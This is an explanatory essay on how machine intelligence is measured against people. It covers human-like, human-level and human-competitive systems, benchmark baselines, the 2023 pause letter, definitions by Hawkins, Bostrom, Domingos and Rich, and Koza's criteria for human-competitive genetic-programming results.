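# Human-competitive intelligence: how it is defined and why the standard moves

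## What does it mean for a machine to compete with human intelligence?

Human-competitive intelligence is the ability of a machine to match people at things that people value. It belongs to a family of definitions under which a machine counts as intelligent, or as generally intelligent, when it does what people do as well as they do it. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad ability that many of the largest AI companies hope to build, also use people as the standard. Researchers have compared machines with people since the early days of the field. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the comparison is appealing because everyone already has a sense of what people can and cannot do.

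People are an odd standard to measure against, though, because they differ from one another and change over time. Two observers can assess the same machine in the same year and disagree about whether it has reached the human standard, without either being wrong about the machine.

### Human-like, human-level and human-competitive

Writers often use three terms interchangeably, though they mean different things. A *human-like* machine works or behaves as people do, whether or not its results are as good. One example is the chess program Maia. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) designed it to predict the move a person will play, whereas ordinary chess engines look for the best move. They compared it with 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, that searched to different depths. Weakening Stockfish did not make it a good model of weaker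 players, because the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak amateurs. Maia, which learned from games between people and does no searching, predicted human moves far more accurately. Each of its nine versions predicted best near the band of player ratings it had learned from. The lowest band is well below the average on the website that supplied the games, so that version of Maia is human-like but not very good at chess. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a successor, Maia-3, with the same goal.

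A *human-level* machine is at least as good as people across a stated range of tasks, whatever method it uses. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested one learning program, the deep Q-network, on 49 Atari video games. On a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester's score was 100%, the paper counted 75% or more as human-level. The program reached that threshold on 29 of the 49 games. The paper stated its range of tasks, as the definition requires, but its threshold was lenient because the program could score 25 percentage points below the tester and still pass.

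A *human-competitive* machine is as good as people at something people value, but not necessarily at anything else. Romero and colleagues cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85–88%. The scores show that these models compete with scientists at answering hard questions, but not whether they could run a laboratory. The computer scientist John Koza gave "human-competitive" strict criteria for single results, but most other writers apply the term loosely to whole systems.

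Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that "human-like" and "human-level" are logically independent, since a machine may match people by very different means, and a machine organized along human lines may perform badly. The chess engines Stockfish and Maia illustrate these two cases in practice.

### The hidden parameters

Calling a machine "as intelligent as a person" leaves at least five things unspecified: the tasks, the people, the tools, the cost and the date.

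*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, discusses some awkward cases for definitions based on tasks. If a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, machines will never fully replace waiters. That hardly matters, so a definition that covers every paid skill without exception is too strict. Or suppose machines take over all hairdressing and give slightly worse haircuts for almost no money. If that doesn't count as human level, machines could replace everybody without ever reaching it. If it does count, then so, apparently, does any machine whose product a buyer prefers to a person's, and many ordinary machines already meet that standard.

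The choice of people to compare the machine with matters as much. Mnih and colleagues used one professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and adds that people and machines should work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools.

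Tools complicate the comparison because people can do more with better ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they define superintelligence relative to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

AI Impacts distinguishes between a machine that can do a person's work at any cost and one that can do it at the same cost as a person. A system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run might show a great deal about what is possible, but it would not replace any workers. Some surveys of AI researchers include cost in their definition of the milestone, which is reached when machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

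It is hard to date the point at which machines begin to compete with human intelligence. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that chess programs did not start playing at human level on any particular day, and that they were already past that level by the time they could easily beat the world champion. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it could reasonably mean several things.

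A little notation keeps these choices in view. Let *T* be the set of tasks. Let *m(x, t)* be the machine's performance on task *x* at date *t*, and let *h(x, t)* be the performance of the chosen people on the same task at the same date. The machine meets the human standard at date *t* when

*m(x, t) ≥ h(x, t)* for every task *x* in *T*.

The human score *h* is always the score of a particular group of people with certain tools and a certain amount of time. The machine score *m* likewise depends on the tools and resources the machine is allowed to use.

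Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool use. "Human-level intelligence" fails this test because people vary so much in ability, schooling and access to tools, and Majumdar dismisses it as a sociological comparison. That seems right about the bare phrase, but it is a weaker objection to comparisons that name the tasks, the people and the budget, since others can check them. Majumdar also objects that people are not general problem-solvers, since they are bad at large-scale arithmetic, for instance. This is a reason to be careful with the word "general", but a machine can still match people at a list of things that people do.

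### How the verdict changes

Under the formula, the machine passes if the smallest value of *m* − *h* across the tasks in *T* is zero or more. The verdict can therefore change in four ways.

- The machine's performance *m* changes, because engineers improve it or give it more computing power.
- Human performance *h* changes, because the same kind of people get better or worse at a task.
- The task set *T* changes. Adding a task can only turn a pass into a fail, and removing one can only turn a fail into a pass.
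- The speaker picks other people, and so puts a different *h* into the formula although nobody's ability has changed.

Only the first is related to progress in AI. The second is a fact about people, and whoever makes the comparison decides the other two.

Here is a small example with invented scores out of 100. The machine is identical in both years.

| Task | Machine, years 1 and 10 | Typical adults, year 1 | Typical adults, year 10 | Professionals, year 1 |
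|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 80 | 55 | 55 | 90 |
| Summarize a contract | 70 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Plan a journey | 60 | 58 | 63 | 75 |
| Does the machine pass? | | Yes | No | No |

In year 1 the machine beats typical adults by 25, 10 and 2 points, so it passes. By year 10 adults have become slightly better at planning journeys, which turns the machine's 2-point lead on that task into a 3-point deficit, and it fails. If someone then decides that journey planning was never a real test of intelligence and removes it from the list, the machine passes again. If the comparison had been with professionals from the start, the machine would have failed on every task in year 1. And if adults lost practice at planning and their score fell from 63 to 58, a machine that had failed would begin to pass without having learned anything.

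Whether a program counts as superhuman at Atari games can depend on which people it is compared with. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) examined Rainbow, a leading game-playing program of the time. Its median score was 200% against the usual human baseline, which comes from Mnih and colleagues, so it looked comfortably superhuman. Its median was 4.2% against the human world records, and it beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues label the usual baseline a beginner's, although Mnih and colleagues called their tester a professional.

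Cutting off Rainbow's games after 30 minutes makes little difference to how it compares with the records, even though the records took hours of play. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score against the records was 2.61% with the 30-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit.

These choices explain much of the contradictory news about AI. Romero and colleagues list some reports that models score around 90% on academic tests across many subjects, and others that the best AI agents reach only 50–70% of human performance. These reports can all be true because they use different tasks and take their human scores from different people. Romero and colleagues add that these people are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online volunteers.

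### Grace's two readings

The formula includes a strict condition, "for every task". In 2014, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that this condition has a strange consequence. Grace set out two readings of "human-level" in notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

On the every-skill reading, the machine must be at least as good as a person at each mental skill. Machines improve faster at some skills than at others, so by the time one matches people at the hardest skill, it will long since have passed them at the easier ones. The first "human-level" machine will therefore look "very super-human", in Grace's words. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of the first AGI, because current models already exceed people in many respects.

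*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. It passed the baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play, but took 78 billion to pass it on the last, *Skiing*. By then its median score across the games was 1,933% of the human baseline. Atari scores often have no natural ceiling, so this doesn't mean the program was nineteen times as skilled as people, but it was clearly far ahead of them on most games by the time it had caught up on all of them.

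On the competitive reading, a machine is human-level when it can compete with a person overall, with strengths in some skills making up for weaknesses in others. Each task gets a weight *w(x)* for its importance, and the machine passes when the sum of *w(x)* × [*m(x, t)* − *h(x, t)*] over all tasks is zero or more. If the tasks are weighted equally, the machine in the table passes this test against the typical adults of year 10, because its surplus of 35 points on two tasks outweighs its shortfall of 3 on the other.

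The two readings can rank programs in opposite orders. MuZero, another game-playing program, had a higher average score than Agent57, at 5,662% of the human baseline against 4,766%. But it beat the baseline on only 51 games, and its scores ranged from 27,469% on *Beam Rider* to no better than random play on *Venture*. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a capped average, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, so that very high scores in some games can't offset poor scores in others. On that measure Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%.

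Grace preferred the every-skill reading because the competitive one counts too many machines. Firms pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman. Measuring by jobs replaced has the same problem. Almost everyone once worked in farming, so by that measure farm machinery reached human level long ago. A machine can be worth as much as a person without having agency or superior thinking, the traits that make the subject interesting. Requiring some minimum at every skill would exclude the microscope, but the higher the minimum, the closer the definition comes to the every-skill reading.

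Grace acknowledged that the strict reading also has a drawback. A machine with a few persistent gaps in its abilities may have most of the effects people expect from human-level AI well before it technically qualifies.

### The open letter of March 2023

The phrase "human-competitive" reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, opens with the risks of "human-competitive intelligence" and later describes current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It does not define the term. A footnote cites two papers, both on GPT-4, to support the claim about general tasks.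 The date of the comparison is clear, but the letter does not specify the tasks, people, tools or cost involved.

Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, paraphrased human-competitive intelligence as intelligence that "can rival human intelligence" in its notice *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. That sounds like a claim about human intelligence as a whole, but the Future of Life Institute meant something narrower. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, described current systems as already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks. It distinguished them from a future AGI that would be competitive with "humanity's best" at almost any task. The second description covers more tasks and changes the comparison from people in general to the most capable people.

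In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre of the same institute later tried to clarify the terms. He grants that there is no single human level, because people differ widely at any given kind of mental work, and proposes "human-competitive" as a convenient label for one grade of general-purpose AI. But the main text puts such a system at the level of a typical professional, while the accompanying table puts it at the level of an average human, who cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray.

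## How did Hawkins and Blakeslee, Bostrom, and Domingos define intelligence by comparison with people?

Well before the open letter, three popular books defined machine intelligence by comparison with people. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins and Sandra Blakeslee asked how the human brain works and counted a machine as intelligent if it works in a similar way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared machines with people by how well they perform. Pedro Domingos, in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), described AI as the attempt to get computers to do whatever people still do better. Changes in people affect these three standards differently.

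### Hawkins and Blakeslee: intelligence as prediction

Hawkins founded the handheld-computer company Palm before he turned to brain research, and Blakeslee is a science journalist. They thought AI researchers were wrong to judge machines by their behavior. They based their own definition on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. They argued that intelligence is the capacity to remember patterns in the world and use those memories to predict what comes next.

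They started from a suggestion that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made in 1978. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether a region deals with sight, hearing or language, so perhaps every region does the same thing to whatever signals reach it. Hawkins and Blakeslee tried to work out what that one thing is. Simplified, their account goes like this:

1. The senses send the cortex a stream of changing patterns. Each region stores the order in which patterns usually arrive, much as people remember a tune as a sequence of notes.
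2. Part of a stored sequence brings back the rest. A few notes are enough to recall the tune.
3. The cortex stores what stays constant and ignores a good deal of detail, which is why people recognize a tune in any key and a face from many angles.
4. Regions form a hierarchy. The lowest ones handle brief, local details such as the edges of a shape. Each region passes a summary upward, and the region above learns sequences of summaries.
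5. Predictions travel back down. Once a higher region has recognized the tune, its signals prepare the lower ones for the next note. If a different note arrives, the mismatch travels up the hierarchy until some region can account for it, and the listener notices that something is wrong.

Their best-known example is a front door. If somebody moved the knob slightly while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though you had not been thinking about it. You would also notice a change in the door's weight, its color or the sound of its hinges. Nobody checks these properties one by one on arriving home, so Hawkins and Blakeslee concluded that the brain constantly predicts all of them.

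This is why Hawkins and Blakeslee considered behavior the wrong test. A person lying still in a dark room can think and understand without doing anything an observer could score. They also drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers look fluent, but he understands none of them. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A computer might pass in the same way, without understanding the messages. Hawkins and Blakeslee also thought the test had narrowed people's ambitions. They hoped for machines that would have a memory like the cortex but need not have human senses or emotions. One might take input from weather sensors around the world and come to understand storms as people understand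 everyday objects.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Turing. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang points out that Turing offered imitation as a sufficient sign of thinking, not a necessary one, and accepted that machines might think very differently from people. The thinker in the dark room, who has not taken the test, is therefore not a counterexample. The Chinese room is a more serious problem because it is supposed to show that something can pass the test without understanding. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the man, the book and the room might together understand Chinese, which philosophers still dispute.

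Hawkins revised the theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the earlier book, the whole hierarchy worked together to recognize an object. In the new one, he proposed that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns, small vertical units of the cortex, learns models of complete objects by itself. A column needs movement to do this. As a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, the column tracks where the finger is relative to the cup and links each sensation to a location, using something like map coordinates that Hawkins calls a reference frame. Many columns do this at once with different inputs, and they settle on a single answer by a kind of voting. Columns still make predictions, mainly to find errors in their models.

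Hawkins's definition shifted from remembering and predicting patterns to learning a model of the world. He also wrote that to qualify as intelligent, a machine would need to learn continuously, learn through movement, hold many models and store its knowledge in reference frames. A program that beat every human expert but learned nothing after its release would not meet the first requirement.

### Bostrom: intelligence as performance

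Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more interested in what a mind can do than in how. He defined a superintelligence as a mind whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains" that matter. In the notation of the previous section, *m* has to be far above *h* on nearly every task, though he puts no number on "far" or "nearly". The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, set a stricter standard in 1965. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" has to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

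Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarized for her reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on problems that divide into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than people at what they already do.

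Each form of superintelligence changes the comparison with people slightly. For speed, the test can require the same quality of answer in less time. For collective superintelligence, Bostrom's standard is any *current* cognitive system. That presumably includes companies and scientific communities as well as individuals, so people could raise the standard by organizing better. The quality form needs tasks beyond what people do, because everyone scores zero on tasks that no person can do.

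Grace suspected that speed was the more basic advantage. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Bostrom thought the difference mattered less in the long run because any of the three forms could eventually build the others.

Bostrom defined "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", using the wording from a series of expert surveys he had conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, the respondents gave combined median estimates of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom warned that the samples were small, and thought the estimates gave too little weight to late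 dates.

The wording is imprecise. A typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner, so on a literal reading the machine would have to do these jobs only as well as an untrained person, which is barely a requirement. Most respondents probably had in mind a typical member of each profession, a much higher standard. "Most" is also ambiguous. If it means more than half of all professions, a machine could qualify by doing 501 out of 1,000, even if it were useless at the other 499. If it means the professions that employ most workers, the list could be far shorter.

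### Why Bostrom expected no halt at human level

These ambiguities did not trouble Bostrom much, because he doubted that machines would stay at human level for long. He compared AI progress to a train that is likely to rush straight through "Humanville Station". The human level is where biological evolution has brought one species, and computers face different limits. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he estimated that their components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Computers can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and software is easy to copy and edit.

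According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom also followed Eliezer Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The range of human intelligence looks enormous to ordinary observers, but on a scale that includes much greater minds it might be a narrow band that a fast-improving machine would soon cross.

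For the speed of the crossing he offered a simple equation, which Grace set out in *Superintelligence 6*:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise when the system was near human level, because success would attract money and researchers. Later the system would reach a "crossover", after which its own work would contribute more to its improvement than people's work does. Each improvement would then bring the next one sooner. He thought difficulty might stay low or even fall, since the project could buy more hardware and the system could quickly read much of what people have written. He concluded that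 the transition to superintelligence would more likely take between minutes and years than decades.

Grace did not find this convincing. More effort alone does not bring a project to crossover, because the project must also contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. At that rate the feedback would take a very long time to matter.

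The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, raised a different doubt. He suggested that problems may become complex so quickly that human and machine intelligence reach the same limit. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge.

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, disputes the narrow band, arguing that experience has not supported it, and some of the evidence is in Bostrom's own book. According to his table of game-playing programs, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than Samuel in 1955, but no program beat the world champion until 1994, 39 years later. Human programmers made the improvements, so this gap does not refute a prediction about machines that improve themselves, but it does suggest that the human range can be wide as long as people are in charge of the improvements.

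How much a moving standard matters depends on who is right about how fast machines will cross the human range. If they cross it in a week, it makes little difference whether people are slowly getting better or worse, because nobody's education changes noticeably in that time. If the crossing takes 39 years, a new generation will have grown up by the end.

### Does Bostrom ever define intelligence?

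Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, objected that Bostrom defines superintelligence without first defining intelligence. He contrasted this with precision engineering. Machine tools have long been more precise than human hands, and engineers can say exactly what this means because they measure precision by the tolerance of the finished part. They also know that precision has limits. Lawrence thought that without a similar definition of intelligence, Bostrom could switch between aspects of it as his argument required.

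Lawrence suspected that no machine could surpass people in every respect. People think far faster than they can communicate. By his rough figures, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second but communicates only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of ten trillion to one. For an ordinary networked computer, the ratio is about ten to one. He suggested that people may owe some of their emotional intelligence to this limit, because it forces them to guess what others are thinking. A machine without the limit might never acquire the same ability, but imposing it would remove one of the machine's main advantages.

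Bostrom defines intelligence only briefly. Early in *Superintelligence*, he describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Brundage also cites a later passage in which Bostrom treats intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can achieve its goals. These definitions are not very precise, but they rule some things out.

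People can compare performances without a theory of intelligence, for example by checking who won a game of chess or whose diagnosis was correct. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparison is more fundamental than measurement, since people can often rank things by a property that has no natural unit. Applying Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only comparisons of this kind, one domain at a time.

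Bostrom's growth equation treats intelligence as a quantity with a rate of change, but a list of domains in which machines beat people does not provide such a quantity. Lawrence's objection seems right on this point. His doubt about surpassing people in every respect is less convincing, since Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows a few exceptions. Lawrence also argued that uncertainty about the future limits how useful any intelligence can be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has limits but finds that they leave AI plenty of room to improve on people.

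### Domingos and Rich: whatever people still do better

Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote in *The Master Algorithm* that the goal of AI is to teach computers to do "what humans currently do better". The magazine Strategic Finance quotes the passage in its review of the book. He considered learning arguably the most important of these abilities, because a computer needs it to keep up with a person for long and can use it to acquire the others in time.

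Elaine Rich had already defined AI in a 1983 textbook as the study of how to get computers to do things "at which, at the moment, people are better". In *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, Ertel (2017) prefers this to definitions that refer to the higher mental abilities of humans. Those definitions would make every computer an AI system, because computers can memorize a long text and multiply two 20-digit numbers, which would be impressive in a person. Rich's definition excludes these tasks because computers already do them better than people.

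The price is that the definition moves by construction. At date *t*, the subject matter of AI is the set

*D(t)* = all tasks *x* for which *h(x, t)* > *m(x, t)*,

where *m* is now the score of the best machine available for each task. Whenever a machine catches up with people on a task, that task drops out of *D*. Bostrom's book lists the best Go programs as very strong amateurs and estimates that they might beat the world champion in about a decade, so in 2014 Go was still a proper subject for AI. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The game had not changed, but on Rich's definition getting computers to play it well was no longer AI. And this assumes that "people" means the best players. If it means typical adults, Go had left the field years earlier.

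If machines one day matched or surpassed people at everything, *D(t)* would be empty and AI in Rich's sense would have no subject matter left. This is the same condition as human level on Grace's every-skill reading, except that a different machine may be the best at each task. A large enough collection of specialized programs could therefore meet it without any one of them being generally intelligent.

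Rich and Domingos were describing a research field, and it is acceptable to define a field by work that could run out, as medicine's would if nobody fell ill. Their phrase would fail as a definition of intelligence, because a machine does not become less capable by overtaking people. This criticism therefore applies mainly to readers who use the phrase to decide whether a particular machine is intelligent. Ertel predicted that Rich's definition would still be up to date in 2050, which implies that people will still be better than machines at something.

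Ertel counts machine learning as a central part of AI because people learn so much better than computers. Under Rich's definition, machine learning would therefore stop being part of AI once computers learned better than people. Domingos's wording has the same consequence, although he treats learning as the key to everything else.

Domingos also conjectured that a single "master algorithm" could derive all knowledge from data, a larger ambition that did not depend on comparison with people. In his SIAM News review, *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the case for this incoherent because Domingos's arguments rely on different meanings of "single", "universal" and "learning". Domingos based one argument on the uniform structure of the cortex, the same observation that Hawkins and Blakeslee had used. But he was also willing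 to count a system that combines the votes of several very different algorithms as a master algorithm. Davis replied that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against such a system.

### Where the three fit in Wang's typology

Wang sorts definitions of AI by what a machine and a human mind have in common under each definition. He describes both the machine and the mind by their inputs, internal states and actions.

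- *Structure*: the machine resembles the brain in all three.
- *Behavior*: the inputs and actions are similar, whatever happens inside. The Turing test is the standard example.
- *Capability*: the machine gives similar solutions to similar problems, so a list of problems it can solve represents its intelligence.
- *Function*: the machine carries out a mental function, such as learning or planning, in a similar way to people, though the particular inputs and outputs may differ.
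- *Principle*: one general rule, such as making the best possible decision from experience, connects everything the system has perceived with everything it does.

Wang puts *On Intelligence* in the category of structure, together with projects to simulate the brain. He mainly criticizes this approach for being too closely tied to people. Flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable goals for an engineer, but someone who confuses them will reject many good aircraft. The criticism applies only partly to *On Intelligence*. Hawkins and Blakeslee wanted to copy the cortex's basic operation, and a machine that sensed the weather would share neither its inputs nor its actions with people. In that respect their definition is closer to a principle.

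Bostrom defines both HLMI and superintelligence by capability. Wang thinks "superintelligence" makes sense under this kind of definition, because engineers can keep adding to the problems that machines solve while the set that people can solve "roughly remains the same". Whether the standard moves depends largely on whether that assumption about people is true. If intelligence is defined by a principle instead, Wang sees no room for superintelligence, because a machine might be more powerful than people at certain problems but would still follow rules that its designers already understood.

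Rich's definition is also about capability, but it excludes whatever machines can already do. Wang argues that such definitions are self-defeating, since a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a computer solves it. Domingos's emphasis on learning brings his definition closer to one based on function, and the master algorithm, if it existed, would be a principle.

Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their leading textbook, put a later version of Rich's definition among those that call for machines to act like humans. That is a little misleading, because Rich asked for computers that do things as well as people, which they could do in completely unhuman ways. Sweeney's survey suggests that most researchers were working on machines of this kind. Of 996 works on AI cited in the textbook, 987 aimed at an ideal standard of correct reasoning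 or action, and only 27 modeled human thought or behavior. Yet nine of the ten general reference works she checked defined AI by its likeness to people.

Wang argues that the five approaches have different goals, so progress on one need not bring progress on another. In his 2022 paper he adds that it makes little sense to ask which of two systems is more intelligent if their designers meant different things by the word. In practice, most of these approaches still test systems by giving them tasks. Wang would rather measure how quickly a system's score rises with experience than how high it is at a given moment. Domingos, who cared most about the ability to learn, could have used this distinction, because a quickly rising score shows that ability, while a high score shows that a system has a skill.

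### Three changes in people

The table shows how three hypothetical changes affect the standard, using the skill of finding a route across a city as an example. First, navigation devices take over the skill from drivers. Then the devices stay the same, but better schooling makes people better at planning routes. Finally, people stop practicing and forget how to do it.

| Definition | A tool takes over a skill | People become better educated | People lose a skill |
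|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-like prediction (2004) or learning a model of the world (2021) | No change | No change | No change |
| HLMI | Rises if workers may use the tool | Rises | Falls |
| Superintelligence | Rises if people may use the tool | Rises | Falls |
| What people still do better | The skill leaves AI | Some skills may return to AI | The skill may leave AI |

The standard in the first row never changes because Hawkins and Blakeslee did not measure intelligence by success at particular tasks. A person who learns or forgets the streets of a city has the same kind of cortex as before. But a stable standard is not much use if nobody can agree on how to apply it. Wang notes that brain-inspired systems resemble the brain in different ways, and that researchers largely disagree about which resemblances matter.

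Whether a machine counts as HLMI depends on how well the typical worker performs, much as the verdict on the invented machine in the previous section depended on how well typical adults plan journeys. The tool complicates this comparison because it is also a machine. If workers may use it, the human score includes the tool's contribution, and the machine being tested has to match worker and tool together. Neither the survey's wording nor Bostrom's definition of superintelligence makes clear whether workers may use it.

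The standard for superintelligence moves in the same directions, but this matters less because the machine has to be far ahead of people. If "greatly exceeds" meant scoring ten times as high as people, a machine that scored twelve times as high would still qualify after people improved by 10%, but one that scored just over ten times as high would not.

The status of route-finding changes most under the definitions of Rich and Domingos. It stops counting as AI when the devices become better than drivers, and it would count again if education put drivers back ahead, even though the devices had become no worse. The oddest case is in the last column, where people are still slightly better than the devices and then lose the skill. Route-finding would then stop counting as AI, just as it does when engineers improve the devices enough, and these definitions give no way to distinguish the two cases.

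## When does a machine's result count as equal to a person's?

Unlike the definitions so far, which rate machines, John Koza's rates what machines produce, and it gives "human-competitive" its strictest meaning. He wanted to judge the output of genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs. A run starts with a population of random programs. The computer scores each one on a task the researcher has specified, makes a new generation by copying, altering and recombining the better ones, and repeats the process many times.

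In *Definition of “Human-Competitive”* (2003), a page published by his company, Koza complained that AI researchers often demonstrated their methods on toy problems that mattered to nobody outside their own circle. After 50 years, he wrote, it was time for the field to deliver something better.

### The eight criteria

Koza counts a result as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria, a list he repeated in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010).

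- *Patents* (one criterion). Somebody patented the same thing in the past, or the result improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent as a new invention today.
- *Publication* (three criteria). The result is at least as good as one that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time. Or it is at least as good as one that an internationally recognized panel of experts put in an archive. Or it deserves publication as a new scientific result, whatever produced it.
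- *Long-standing problems* (three criteria). The result is at least as good as the latest human solution to a problem that people have solved better and better over the years. Or it is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement in its field when people first discovered it. Or it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- *Contests* (one criterion). The result wins a regulated competition against people or against programs that people wrote, or at least holds its own.

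Koza wanted all eight criteria to be independent of AI research. A result has to earn the rating as if a person had made it. It can't qualify just because AI researchers find it interesting or because it is remarkable that a machine produced it.

Only the contest criterion guarantees that people and machines attempt the same task under the same rules. The other seven mostly rely on institutions that already judge human work, such as patent offices and journals. This means machines are mostly compared with a select group, since most people never patent or publish anything.

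### A filter from 1917

In 1996 Koza and three colleagues used genetic programming to design a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. Each program gave instructions for building a circuit from a very simple starting point, and a simulator tested the result. The best circuit in the first random generation had just one capacitor, which diverted some of the unwanted signal to ground. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each made of a capacitor and an inductor. It met the specification and infringed a patent that George Campbell had obtained in 1917.

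The circuit passes the patent criterion because Campbell had patented the design, though for the same reason it would not qualify as a new invention today. It very probably passes as an achievement of its time. It fails as a new scientific result because no journal would publish an 80-year-old filter as a new filter. A journal might publish it as a new result in genetic programming, but the arm's-length rule excludes that. It probably also fails against the latest human solution, because later engineers, such as Wilhelm Cauer in the 1930s, improved on Campbell's design. It is debatable whether the problem is indisputably difficult, and the circuit was never in a contest. The patent alone doesn't show whether the circuit meets the two criteria about journals and archives.

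One pass is enough, so the filter is human-competitive. But it is competitive with the engineers of 1917. In the notation used earlier, the comparison is

*m(x, 1996) ≥ h(x, 1917)*,

with 79 years between the two dates. The people and the machine also had different tools, since Campbell had no circuit simulator.

Several of Koza's criteria allow a gap of this kind. They compare a result with an old patent, journal article or achievement, so the human standard stays fixed. Campbell's filter was an achievement in its day, whatever engineers learned after 1917. But the criteria for new inventions, new scientific results and the latest human solution become harder to meet as knowledge accumulates, even if the machine stays the same.

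Sometimes a machine's result is compared with human work from the same time. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) describe an antenna they evolved for a NASA spacecraft, which carried it into space in 2006. Another group was working on an antenna by traditional methods at the same time, so the evolved antenna was compared with what engineers could do then.

### The record

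By December 2003, Koza had counted 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming. Twenty-one of them infringed a patent or did the same job as a patented invention, and two more were patentable new inventions. By 2010, Koza knew of at least 76 such results, in fields from quantum computing to lens design.

Most of the results that matched patented inventions did not copy them, so in this report they count as human-competitive but not human-like. Koza looked at six patented circuits and six patented lens systems whose functions genetic programming had duplicated. In each group, only one of the six evolved designs infringed the corresponding patent. Some of the others used the inventor's principle in a form that the patent didn't cover, and the rest didn't resemble the inventor's solution at all. Koza's explanation was that a patent describes one solution among many, and nothing in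 the search steers it toward the one a person thought of.

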